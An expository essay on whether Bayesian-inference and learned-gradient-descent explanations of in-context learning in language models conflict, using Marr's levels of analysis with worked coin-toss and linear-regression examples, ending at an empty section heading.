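# Bayesian and learned-algorithm accounts of in-context learning: do they answer different questions?

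## In-context learning, the two accounts of it, and Marr's three levels

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to pick up a task from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers on the connections between its units. Training automatically adjusts these numbers, repeatedly, until the network's predictions fit a very large body of text, and the usual way to teach the network something further is to adjust them again. With in-context learning, the user instead writes a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model handles the next case as though it had been trained on them, "without adapting its parameters", as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent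 for in-context learning* (2023) puts it.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish". The last line alone could just as well continue with "a physicist", but the first two lines make a nationality more likely. Removing them removes this effect, because the prompt does not change the model's weights.

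Nobody had trained GPT-3 to learn from examples, and prompts made of examples look odd next to ordinary text. A biography moves from a person's name to their nationality and occupation, whereas these prompts jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Researchers also produce the ability on purpose in much smaller networks. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes how they draw a random function, compute its value at several random inputs, put these pairs in the prompt, and train the network to predict the value at one more input, then repeat with a new function. In terms of inputs and outputs, the trained network is like any textbook learning method, since it takes in a dataset and returns predictions. By that standard, ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a straight line to points, is also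 an in-context learner. Much of the precise evidence comes from these small networks, but the puzzle came from large ones, so it matters which kind a given result concerns.

### The Bayesian account

According to the Bayesian account, a model's in-context predictions are those of a reasoner who starts with a prior over possible tasks and updates it on the examples in the prompt. A prior is the set of probabilities that the reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the probabilities after the data:

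P(task | examples) = P(examples | task) × P(task) / P(examples)

Some invented numbers show the rule at work on the prompt about Einstein and Gandhi. Suppose only two tasks are possible, "give the occupation" with prior probability 0.75 and "give the nationality" with 0.25. Suppose also that a word like "German" or "Indian" turns up with probability 0.9 if the task is nationality and 0.01 if it is occupation. After the Einstein line the probability of the nationality task has gone from 0.25 to about 0.97, and after the Gandhi line it is above 0.999. The reasoner does not then have to pick the winning task and drop the other. The Bayesian predictor keeps them all and averages:

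P(next word | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(next word | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. With two examples, it nearly matches the nationality task's answer, and with no examples, it gives more probability to "a physicist".

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning by the coherence of documents. A page of short biographies, for example, has a hidden theme, which they call a concept, and a network that predicts the page well has to infer the concept from the early sentences to guess the later ones. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the network can infer it in the same way. Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised source of text. They assume that the network has fitted its training text exactly, which lets them reason about the text without describing the network's inner workings. Their title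 calls the inference "implicit", and they present the learning as a consequence of Bayesian inference "without an explicit inference algorithm". The Bayesian account therefore doesn't require GPT-3 to contain a list of tasks with a probability beside each. According to a survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), they were the first to interpret in-context learning this way, and several groups have since extended the idea.

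### The learned-algorithm account

The learned-algorithm account holds that the network carries out an identifiable learning procedure in its forward pass, the single run from input to output that produces a prediction. Two groups arrived at this account in successive months in late 2022, both working with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text, and an operation called attention lets each position draw on the others. The weights do not change during a forward pass, but the activations depend on the prompt, so any learning has to happen in the activations.

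Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, propose that the activations encode a second, much smaller model, which the layers train on the examples as they go. They say that earlier work asked what functions a network can learn in context, whereas they ask how it learns them. Their test case is linear regression, where the learner must use examples to recover the hidden coefficients that turn each input into an output. The candidate procedures include gradient descent, which starts with a guess at the coefficients and repeatedly takes a step in the direction that reduces the misfit fastest, and ridge regression, which calculates the coefficients in one go from a formula that penalizes large ones.

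von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, commit themselves to one procedure. Their hypothesis is that in-context learning in a transformer's forward pass is gradient-based optimisation of a loss, a measure of misfit, which the network builds from the examples in the prompt. They back it by showing that a single simplified attention layer can carry out one gradient step. They are also fairly modest about its reach: they expect their results on simplified networks to explain "a limited part of a complex process", and they allow that gradient descent may be one of many methods. The list of candidates has indeed kept growing. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a method that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025)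 proposes a variant called kernel gradient descent for tasks where the model has to sort inputs into classes.

People took the two accounts for rivals partly because of the papers' titles, which call in-context learning Bayesian inference in one case and gradient descent in the other, and so read as competing answers to one question. The accounts also share almost no vocabulary. A Bayesian reasoner has a prior, whereas gradient descent is specified by a starting point, a step size and a number of steps, and for most choices of these its predictions differ from the Bayesian predictor's. Some results also seem to contradict the Bayesian account directly. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply priors for statistical models, describes work from the same year which found that released language models violate a condition any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of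 the data carries no information, and which concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Even so, the two accounts were never completely opposed. Akyürek and colleagues, who support the learned-algorithm account, report that their larger trained networks give the same answers as the Bayesian predictor. The dispute over whether networks implement gradient descent or a method that uses curvature is among supporters of the learned-algorithm account, and the Bayesian account doesn't depend on its outcome. A distinction from the study of vision helps clarify who disagrees with whom.

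### Marr's levels and the cash register

In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, the neuroscientist David Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio (1976) proposed four "nearly independent" levels for describing a complex system such as a brain: the computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the mechanisms that implement an algorithm, and the hardware. Marr later merged these into three. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalls that they started from an older list, which he and Werner Reichardt had drawn up for the visual system of the fly. The top level of that list was behaviour, which Marr insisted on replacing with computation.

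What he wanted from the change comes out in Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, where he takes apart a supermarket cash register. At the computational level one asks what the machine does and why. What it does is addition: it takes two numbers to their sum. Why addition, and not multiplication? Marr's answer lies in what shoppers think fair:

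- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not change the bill.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately comes to the same total.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr says that these rules define addition, so that a machine which respects them has to add. (As bare algebra they leave a little room, since the cube root of the sum of the cubes obeys all four. Once paying for two piles means handing over two sums of money that must together equal the single bill, only addition is left.)

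The algorithmic level covers how the numbers are represented and the steps that work on them. A cash register might use decimal digits, start with the rightmost column and carry when a column passes nine. It could also use binary or, more slowly, Roman numerals. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. These are wires and transistors in the register, or a brain and a pencil when a child adds the same columns in the same order. In a neural network, they are the weights and units.

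Marr describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". An algorithm has to compute the right function and run on the available hardware, but there is usually a wide choice of algorithms that do both. His work on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the difference between the two eyes' images, is an example. He and Poggio published one algorithm for it in 1976 and another in 1979, both with the same theory of what stereo vision computes and why. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm and not the first. Marr adds that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or given too little information, so a system's errors are a good place to look for evidence of which algorithm it uses.

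Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, recommend Marr's levels to machine learning researchers because debates in the field often repeat without being resolved. One of their cases is the complaint that a network trained to play Atari games does not really know what a paddle or a ball is. This could mean that the goal was wrong, since the designers trained the network to score highly and not to know about objects, or that the network is the wrong sort of machinery for representing objects. Answering one of these complaints does not answer the other. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, note that people who study language models, unlike people who study brains, can start a computational-level analysis from a training objective that people wrote down.

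Learning does not quite fit into Marr's three levels. Poggio came to think that it should be a level of its own, above computation, because a scientist who knows how a system learns may be able to reproduce its abilities without knowing what it computes. Keith Nishihara, in a comment printed at the end of Poggio's paper, preferred to treat learning as one more thing to analyse, with its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms. Nishihara's approach is more useful for in-context learning because the thing to explain is itself a learner. We can ask what it computes and why, by what steps, and in which parts of the network.

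### A coin at three levels

Take a coin of unknown bias, where the bias is the long-run share of heads. It has come up heads 7 times in 10 tosses. What is the probability of heads on the next toss? With a uniform prior, which treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a posterior proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)³, where θ is the bias. The Bayesian predictor is the average of θ under this posterior:

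(7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.667

In general it is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

One way to get this number is to count heads and tosses, add one to the heads and two to the tosses, and divide heads by tosses. Another is to start with an estimate of 0.5 and, without tallying heads, correct it after every toss, moving it towards 1 for heads and towards 0 for tails. If there have been t tosses before, the estimate moves by 1/(t+3) of the error, which is the gap between the estimate and the result. The first toss therefore moves the estimate by a third of the error and the second by a quarter. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, in any order, the estimate is 0.667. Each correction is a gradient descent step on the squared error. The two procedures give the same estimates for every possible sequence of tosses, so someone who saw only their predictions couldn't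 tell them apart.

Now keep the correcting rule and fix the step at 0.1.

| Procedure | After heads | After heads, tails | After tails, heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correcting, step 1/(t+3) | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correcting, fixed step 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

The fixed step gives more weight to recent tosses, so order matters. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, its estimate ranges from 0.555 if all the heads came first to 0.696 if they came last. The Bayesian predictor ignores order because the tosses are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Gradient descent with a fixed step is therefore a learning algorithm whose outputs differ from those of the Bayesian predictor.

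Suppose someone finds a device whose predictions for coin tosses fit (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2) perfectly. They then know what the device computes, at least for the sequences tried. Marr's computational level also asks why this function suits the problem, and the formula alone doesn't explain that. The biases of the coins may be spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which case no other prediction has a smaller expected squared error. Or a programmer may have added the one and the two to avoid dividing by zero before the first toss.

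Changing the coins can change which prediction is best without changing the rule a device follows. Suppose half the coins in a bag are exactly fair and the other half have biases spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a coin from this bag shows 7 heads in 10 tosses, the Bayesian predictor gives 0.573, because the coin is more likely to be fair than not. A device that still answers 0.667 fits Laplace's formula as well as before, but its answer is no longer the best one. How well the fixed step of 0.1 works also depends on the coins. Answering 0.495 after heads and then tails is a small mistake if the coin's bias never changes, but if the bias drifts from one toss to the next, it makes sense to give recent tosses more weight. A reasoner who knew about the drift would do so too.

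## The argument that the two accounts answer different questions

If the Bayesian account is about Marr's computational level and the learned-algorithm account is about his algorithmic level, they conflict no more than "the cash register adds" conflicts with "the cash register starts with the rightmost column". Psychologists who build Bayesian models of human thinking have long defended them in this way. Ku and colleagues now make the same case for language models, and Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, make it in an older dispute over whether minds work by manipulating symbols, as logic and grammar do. (Thomas Griffiths and R. Thomas McCoy are authors of both papers.) For in-context learning, the argument goes like this:

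1. What a system computes, and why, is one question. By what steps it does so is another. An answer to one does not compete with an answer to the other.
2. A Bayesian model answers the question of what and why. It states the problem, which is to predict from a few examples given a prior over tasks, and it gives the best possible solution.
3. Gradient descent, or whatever other procedure runs in the network's layers, answers the question of how.
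4. Both answers can therefore be true of the same network, provided that the procedure's outputs come close to the Bayesian solution.

Ku and colleagues illustrate the difference between the questions with bird flight, a comparison that goes back to Marr. All birds are subject to the same laws of lift and drag, but species flap and soar in different ways, so a description of how a gull flaps is not an alternative to aerodynamics.

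The claim that the Bayesian predictor is the best possible solution follows from the training objective. At each point in the training text, a language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the next token. Suppose the source of the text picks a task from the task distribution and then produces examples of it. The true conditional probabilities give the lowest possible average loss, and for this source they are the probabilities the Bayesian predictor assigns. A network that reached the lowest possible average loss would therefore match the Bayesian predictor on every prompt the source could produce, whatever computation its layers performed.

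Reasoning from the training objective can be useful even when nobody knows what procedure the model uses. McCoy and his co-workers predicted that a model trained on text prediction would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where this ought to make no difference. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. It decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The training objective gives a reason for the gap between 30 and 29, which nothing about counting as a procedure would explain.

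### The condition in the argument

The conclusion depends on the procedure coming close to the Bayesian solution. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend Marr's levels for studying the insides of neural networks, and stress that accounts at different levels must be consistent and that each constrains the others. If a network computes the Bayesian predictor, it can't be running a procedure with different outputs. If it has too few layers to run a certain procedure, it may be unable to compute some functions.

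Whether a particular network meets the condition is an empirical question, and some networks might not. For the mixed bag of fair and biased coins, after 7 heads in 10 tosses, the Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 0.573 and Laplace's rule gives 0.667. A network that answers 0.667 has an average loss of 0.702 on the next toss (using natural logarithms), and the lowest possible loss is 0.683. The difference is less than 3%, so training corrects the error only weakly, and a small network might well end up with the simpler rule.

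The argument establishes that both accounts can be true of one network. Showing that both are true requires measuring how far the network's predictions are from the Bayesian predictor's and finding evidence about the steps the network uses to compute them. The argument also sets no standard for how close the predictions must be. A network could be very close on average and far off on a few unusual prompts.

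Ku and colleagues think that a Bayesian model remains useful when its predictions are wrong, because a system's departures from the ideal solution are clues to its procedure. For example, when vision-language models describe several objects in a picture, they mix up the features, much as a person might remember a red square and a blue circle as a red circle. They make more errors when the objects share more features, as expected if they process all the objects at once. The effect of order could be a similar clue for in-context learning. If a network favours recent coin tosses even though the biases in its training data never changed, it may be correcting its estimate with a fixed step size.

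This tolerance makes Bayesian claims harder to refute. In *Letting structure emerge*, a critique of Bayesian models of human thinking, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) complain that researchers welcome the facts that fit such a model and leave the others to an algorithmic theory that nobody has developed yet. Ku and colleagues come close to doing this when they write that a language model's failure to behave rationally may reflect the phrasing of the question and not a lack of the underlying ability. That defence is fair if rephrasing the question removes the failure. If nobody has shown this, it seems better to say that the Bayesian claim failed the test.

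### Training and the trained network

"Gradient descent" can refer here to how people train a network or to what the trained network does with a prompt. Hamrick and Mohamed applied Marr's levels to training. In their Atari example, the computational level is the goal of choosing actions that maximise the score, and the algorithmic level is Q-learning, a rule for improving estimates of how much reward each action will bring. The network and the optimiser that adjusts its weights are at the implementation level. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that this analysis doesn't bear on what the trained network represents or which algorithm it runs. They add that, without a way to interpret a network's insides, one can apply the levels to it only trivially, by calling its activations the representations and its forward pass the algorithm.

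Hamrick and Mohamed say that one can focus on a component of a larger system and give it its own goal, algorithm and implementation, and the trained network is such a component.

The choice matters because nobody disputes that training uses gradient descent, since programmers write it into the training code. The learned-algorithm account makes a less obvious claim, that the network carries out a learning procedure in its activations after its weights have stopped changing. Evidence about training is not evidence for this claim. The choice also affects what we can conclude from the psychologists' version of the argument. Saying that a neural network could supply the procedure is informative when the subject is a person, but when the subject is the network itself, it doesn't explain how the network learns from a prompt.

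In the Bayesian account, the prior comes from training. Griffiths and colleagues describe two ways to make a network learn quickly by training it on many tasks. In the first, training finds good starting weights, which act as a prior, and the network learns a new task by taking a few more steps of gradient descent from them. In the second, which covers in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and represent a probability distribution over tasks, and the examples in the context narrow it down. Both have a Bayesian interpretation, but only the first explicitly uses gradient descent to learn the new task.

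### Two names and four claims

The method a claim names doesn't determine the claim's level of analysis. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of formal logic, which can characterise the correct solution to a problem or serve as a hypothesis about the rules people follow when reasoning. Bayes' rule can likewise specify the best inference from the data, or it can be an algorithm in which someone evaluates each hypothesis by its plausibility and its fit to the data. They warn against assuming that something like Bayes' rule is at work inside people's heads when their behaviour looks Bayesian. "Gradient descent" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean the predictions after a given number of steps or the steps themselves.

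The table below gives a testable claim for each reading. Some of the tests use a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity out of a network's activations.

| | As a claim about the function | As a claim about the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian** | On prompts from the task distribution, the network's predictions equal the Bayesian predictor's. *Test:* train a network on tasks whose distribution is known, and compare outputs. | The activations hold a weight for each candidate task. Each example changes the weights by Bayes' rule, and the output averages the tasks' answers using them. *Test:* find the weights with a probe, alter one, and see whether the prediction changes as Bayes' rule requires. |
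| **Gradient descent** | The network's predictions equal those of gradient descent on the examples, for a stated loss, starting point, step size and number of steps. *Test:* compare outputs on prompts where the Bayesian predictor gives a different answer. | The activations hold one estimate of the task, such as the coefficients of a line, and each layer moves it by one gradient step. *Test:* find the estimate with a probe after each layer, alter it, and see whether later layers continue from the altered value. |

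The claims about the function conflict wherever the two formulas give different numbers. For a coin with a uniform prior, both claims can be true if the gradient step size is 1/(t+3), but at most one can be true if it is fixed at 0.1.

The two accounts' claims about the procedure conflict if they concern the same part of the network and the same prompts, because storing a weight for every candidate task is different from storing a single estimate. When both accounts predict the same outputs, researchers have to look inside the network or intervene on it to settle the conflict.

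The levels argument requires reading "Bayesian" as a claim about which function the model computes and "gradient descent" as a claim about how the model computes it. A fully specified procedure determines the outputs, so the two claims are compatible only if the gradient steps produce predictions close to those of the Bayesian predictor. Finding the procedure can therefore refute the Bayesian claim, though several procedures would remain possible if the Bayesian claim were confirmed.

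Gradient descent can also describe the function being computed, while Bayesian inference describes the procedure that computes it. For example, suppose someone takes noisy measurements of a quantity that drifts at random, and both the noise and the drift follow normal distributions. Exact Bayesian updating eventually settles into correcting the estimate by a constant fraction of each error, as gradient descent with a fixed step does.

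Claims that share a name can also conflict. A Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior and one with the prior for the mixed bag give different answers on the same data, so a network cannot match both, even though both can be called "Bayesian" at the computational level. He and colleagues advise researchers to state the level of their main claim. In their example of a model that completes sentences grammatically, the claim that it can do so is computational. The claim that it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural and then chooses the verb is algorithmic, and the claim that particular units encode singular or plural is about implementation.

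### Behaviour without a blueprint

McClelland and colleagues doubt that a Bayesian model of the mind usually describes anything real, even at a high level. They compare human thought to an anthill, which can have an intricate network of passages and rise 7.5 metres above the ground. Ants build it without a blueprint. When certain gases accumulate in the nest, the ants carry grains of dirt outside, which lets the gases escape and produces the architecture as a by-product. McClelland and colleagues think that the structure of human thought arises in a similar way from many simple processes, and that the hypotheses and priors in Bayesian models are abstractions that are "occasionally useful but often misleading".

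McClelland and colleagues describe a case in which an abstraction could mislead. An experimenter hides a toy under one lid several times, and a baby of 8 to 10 months finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy under a second lid, in full view, and after a few seconds the baby reaches for the first one. A traditional explanation is that the baby lacks the hypothesis that objects exist independently of its own actions, or gives it a low prior. McClelland and colleagues prefer a model in which the direction of a reach depends on the hiding event, the look of the lids and the memory of earlier reaches. The model correctly predicts that babies will sometimes reach back to the first place even when there is no hidden toy, which a mistaken belief about the toy can't explain. Experimenters can also produce or remove the error by changing the delay or the number of earlier reaches.

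Another case is people learning which events cause which. Given plenty of time to make explicit predictions, they draw the correct causal inferences, but when they have to respond very quickly, they seem to learn by something more like gradual adjustment of connections. The two tasks have the same statistics, so a computational-level analysis gives the same optimal solution for both and can't explain the difference.

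Ku and colleagues summarise this position as the view that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. McClelland and colleagues take a somewhat milder view. They agree that probability matters, say that their own models often learn to match the statistics of the models' experience, and favour accounts that span several levels. But they reject both treating thought as a choice between structured hypotheses and treating the levels as independent.

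How far this applies to in-context learning depends on the network. When researchers train a small transformer to predict the next value of a random function from examples, the training directly rewards learning from the prompt, so that ability clearly has a function. GPT-3 was trained to predict ordinary text, and its ability to learn from a list of examples could be a by-product. Xie and colleagues try to show that it is not a by-product, but their proof is for idealised text. The objection therefore has more force against Bayesian accounts of released models.

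The experiment on fast and slow responses raises a problem for the learned-algorithm account too. A network might use one procedure for short prompts and another for long ones, and then the question "which algorithm does it run?" would have no single answer.

Griffiths and colleagues accept much of the emergentist view. They think that processes without explicit symbols are an increasingly good account of the algorithmic level, and that it still helps to know what system a network approximates because this explains the network's behavior. That seems right if the approximation is good, but if it's poor, knowing the intended system explains much less.

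### Levels that run together

Marr's levels suit computers particularly well. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) points out that engineers design computers to conform precisely to high-level descriptions of algorithms, so they can ignore the circuits when designing algorithms. But training changes a network's weights directly, and there's no guarantee that the result follows any textbook procedure exactly. Ku and colleagues concede that networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels, and that explanations of how they work may belong partly to each.

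The unclear line between algorithm and weights does little to weaken the argument for compatibility. "This layer takes a gradient step" may be a statement about an algorithm, about weights, or about both, but in each case it concerns how the network arrives at its predictions, which the Bayesian claim about the function leaves open. The unclear line is a bigger problem when deciding between two learned algorithms, because a layer may do something that resembles a gradient step, with deviations that only its particular weights can explain.

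Ku and colleagues also concede that the line between the computational and algorithmic levels is becoming less clear. Their example is resource-rational analysis, which applies the idea of an ideal solution to the procedure itself by looking for the best procedure given the computation it uses. They mention using it to work out how many extra tokens a language model should generate before it answers. On this approach, a few steps of gradient descent could be the rational choice for a network with few layers, and "Bayesian" and "gradient descent" would be parts of one explanation. That explanation would still contain three separate claims, any of which could be false while the others are true: that the network has certain outputs, that it reaches them by certain steps, and that no procedure using the same amount of computation would do better.

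### Matching predictions and actual updating

A network could match the Bayesian predictor perfectly without holding anything like a prior or a posterior. For example, a device can apply Laplace's rule just by counting. Defenders of the Bayesian account can reply that it is only a claim about the function the network computes, so it doesn't require the network to contain these things. This is a good reply, but anyone who relies on it can't then use the match in predictions as evidence that the network weighs up hypotheses.

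*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026), a philosophical paper mainly about Hume's account of causation, makes a narrower point with two imaginary devices that differ only in how they use the same information. In each round a hidden switch is on or off with equal probability. The right response to a digit (0 or 1) is the same digit if the switch is off and the other digit if it is on. One example, such as 0 followed by 1, reveals the setting. Both devices store the probability that the switch is on, update it by Bayes' rule, and report it correctly. One uses it to respond to new digits and is always right. The other ignores it and repeats whatever digit it receives, so it is wrong whenever the switch is on.

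Wu also discusses small transformers whose predictions very closely match exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks. Wu accepts this as evidence that a trained network can approximate the Bayesian predictor, but says it doesn't follow that training by gradient descent is itself Bayesian updating of the weights. The Bayesian account of in-context learning doesn't require training to be Bayesian, because the updating it describes happens over the course of a prompt.

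The example of the two devices matters more for how people test the account. Researchers can ask a language model how probable a hypothesis is, or give it new cases and score its answers, and the model could look Bayesian on one test but not the other. So a claim that a model's predictions are Bayesian has to specify which outputs it covers.

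## Mathematical results: when the two accounts predict the same outputs

The Bayesian and learned-algorithm accounts can both be true of the same network only if its learning procedure gives outputs close to the Bayesian predictor's. Some theorems about this match cover any network that predicts its training text perfectly, whatever its layers do. Others cover a particular kind of layer with particular weights.

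### Why a perfect predictor averages over concepts

Xie and colleagues start from an idealised source of text. To produce a document, the source draws a concept θ from a prior P(θ) and then draws the tokens from a distribution that depends on θ. The document doesn't reveal which concept it came from, so the probability of a prompt is an average over all of them:

P(prompt) = sum over θ of P(θ) × P(prompt | θ)

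To get the probability of the next token, divide the probability of the prompt followed by that token by the probability of the prompt alone:

P(next | prompt) = [sum over θ of P(θ) × P(prompt | θ) × P(next | prompt, θ)] / P(prompt)

By Bayes' rule, P(θ) × P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt) is the posterior probability of θ. Therefore:

P(next | prompt) = sum over θ of P(θ | prompt) × P(next | prompt, θ)

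The right-hand side is the Bayesian predictor. A network that has fitted the source exactly outputs the left-hand side, so it makes the same predictions as the Bayesian predictor.

The derivation assumes only that the network's outputs are correct. A table listing every possible prompt with the right probabilities would also satisfy this assumption, as would a network that reached the same probabilities by running a learning algorithm. A network could compute the posterior and average over it to get these outputs, but the derivation gives no reason to think it does.

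Xie and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs on text from a small artificial source with five concepts. The LSTM is an older design that processes text one token at a time and has no attention layers. Both kinds of network learned from examples in the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the LSTM got 95.8% of the answers right and a 16-layer transformer got 84.7%.

This comparison also gives a reason to be cautious about assuming an exact fit. The LSTM did better than the transformer on prompts, although its loss on new text from the source was slightly worse (1.35 against 1.33). Prompts made of examples are rare in the training text, so a network's errors on them barely affect its average loss. A network could therefore predict ordinary text almost perfectly and still differ noticeably from the Bayesian predictor on these prompts.

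### What Xie and colleagues' theorem adds

Averaging over concepts does not guarantee a good answer. A prompt that jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is unlikely under every concept, and these odd joins between examples might outweigh the evidence in the examples themselves. The theorem gives conditions under which they do not:

- The network matches the source's probabilities exactly.
- Each concept is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves.
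- A separator, such as a line break, stands between examples. Only certain hidden states emit it, and no rival concept makes it much more likely than the prompt's concept does.
- Each example starts in roughly the way that text after a separator starts in the training documents.
- The prompt's concept is one of the training concepts, and the prior covers all of them.
- Under the prompt's concept, any hidden state can follow any other and every token can occur.
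- The prompt's concept is distinguishable from every rival. In each example, the expected evidence for it over the rival must exceed a fixed allowance for the odd join.

To illustrate the last condition with invented numbers, suppose the tokens of an example favour the right concept over its rival by 3 on average, and the join can reduce this by at most 2. Both figures are natural logarithms of probability ratios. Each example then favours the right concept by at least 1 on average, so after ten examples the rival's probability relative to the right concept has typically fallen by a factor of at least about 22,000. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence but still have only one join each.

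Under these conditions, the Bayesian predictor's top answer converges to the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. The theorem doesn't give the number of examples needed, and it covers only the top answer, not the probabilities of the others. Xie and colleagues also prove, under further conditions, that if some rival concepts can't be distinguished, the extra error is roughly inversely proportional to the length of an example. Concepts that are hard to tell apart tend to give similar answers, so confusing them adds little error.

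The theorem therefore assumes that the network's outputs are Bayesian and proves that Bayesian inference works even on strange prompts. This answers Marr's question of why the function suits the problem, but it doesn't show what steps the network uses to compute that function.

### One attention layer, one gradient step

von Oswald and colleagues work in the opposite direction, by specifying the steps. An attention layer uses its weights to turn the activations at each position into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the layer multiplies that position's query with every other position's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each. It then adds the values to the position, each weighted by its score. In a standard transformer, a function called softmax first turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. von Oswald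 and colleagues leave this function out, which makes the layer linear.

Their task is linear regression, where the learner fits coefficients W to N examples, each with an input x_i and an output y_i. Gradient descent on the mean squared error, starting at W₀ with a learning rate η, changes the prediction for a new input x by:

change = −(η/N) × sum over examples of (W₀x_i − y_i) × (x_i · x)

Here x_i · x is the dot product of the two inputs, the same operation that produces an attention score. The formula is a sum over examples with one score each, so a linear attention layer can calculate it. The key is x_i, the query is x, the value is W₀x_i − y_i, and the layer multiplies the sum by η/N. The new input's position holds −W₀x before the layer and the negative of the updated prediction after it, so a final multiplication by −1 gives the prediction.

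The layer also subtracts from each y_i the change in the prediction for x_i. The next layer therefore starts from the remaining errors, and its update equals a second gradient step on the original data. Stacking K layers gives K steps. No position stores W, because the layers update each example's remaining error instead. A probe for the coefficients at a single position might not find them, even though the network runs gradient descent exactly.

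This result proves that suitable weights exist. It doesn't prove that training produces them, which is a matter for experiments. It also relies on some simplifications:

- The layer has no softmax. von Oswald and colleagues report that a single softmax layer, when they trained one, could not match one gradient step.
- Each position holds an input together with its output, whereas a language model receives them as separate tokens. They show that an earlier attention layer can copy each output to the position of its input.
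- The task is linear. For curved functions, they put an ordinary feed-forward network before the attention layer, and the gradient steps then fit a linear model to the features it produces.

### A regression example

Suppose that y = wx + noise, where w has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is normal with variance 1. The Bayesian estimate of w, the mean of its posterior, is:

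w = (sum of xy) / (sum of x² + 1)

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), this is 8/6 = 1.333.

Gradient descent on half the summed squared error, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.11835, reaches the Bayesian estimate in two steps. The gradient is 5w − 8, so the first step moves w to 0.947 and the second moves it to 1.333.

Two linear attention layers give the same result. For a new input of 3, the first layer produces 0.11835 × (2 × 3 + 3 × 6) = 2.84 and reduces the examples' outputs from 2 and 3 to 1.053 and 1.106. The second layer adds 1.16, which brings the prediction to 4.00, matching the Bayesian prediction of 3 × 8/6 = 4. Testing the network on this prompt alone could not distinguish the Bayesian account from the gradient-descent account, because both predict the same output.

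Changing the prompt separates the two:

| Examples in the prompt | Sum of x² | Bayesian estimate | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1.000 | 0.445 |
| (1, 2), (2, 3) | 5 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| (1, 2), (2, 3), (4, 6) | 21 | 1.455 | −1.838 |

In the last row, the step size is too big for the larger inputs, so the first step overshoots to 3.79 and the second falls below zero. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise note that a learning rate tuned to one range of inputs can make gradient descent diverge when the inputs are larger.

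The choice of inputs matters when testing whether the two procedures differ. Both multiply the sum of xy by a number that depends only on the sum of x², so they agree on every prompt whose squared inputs add up to 5, whatever the outputs. A researcher who kept the inputs 1 and 2 and varied only the outputs would always find perfect agreement.

As with the coin, even agreement on every possible prompt would not identify the network's procedure. The network could evaluate the Bayesian formula directly, or update its estimate after each example, moving to 1.0 after the first and 1.333 after the second. It could also take a single gradient step from zero with a step size of 1/(sum of x² + 1), which gives the Bayesian estimate for any data.

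Another candidate is gradient descent with weight decay, which pulls w towards zero at every step. von Oswald and colleagues describe the construction of Akyürek and colleagues as a chain of layers that carries out one such step. In the example, adding ½w² to the loss moves its minimum to the Bayesian estimate, so gradient descent will converge to that estimate if the step size is suitable. At a step size of 0.11835, it comes within 1% of the estimate in four steps when the prompt has both examples, but needs 18 steps when the prompt has only (1, 2). A network that can carry out only four steps would therefore come close to the Bayesian estimate on the two-example prompt but not on the other.

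### Gradient steps as a Bayesian estimate

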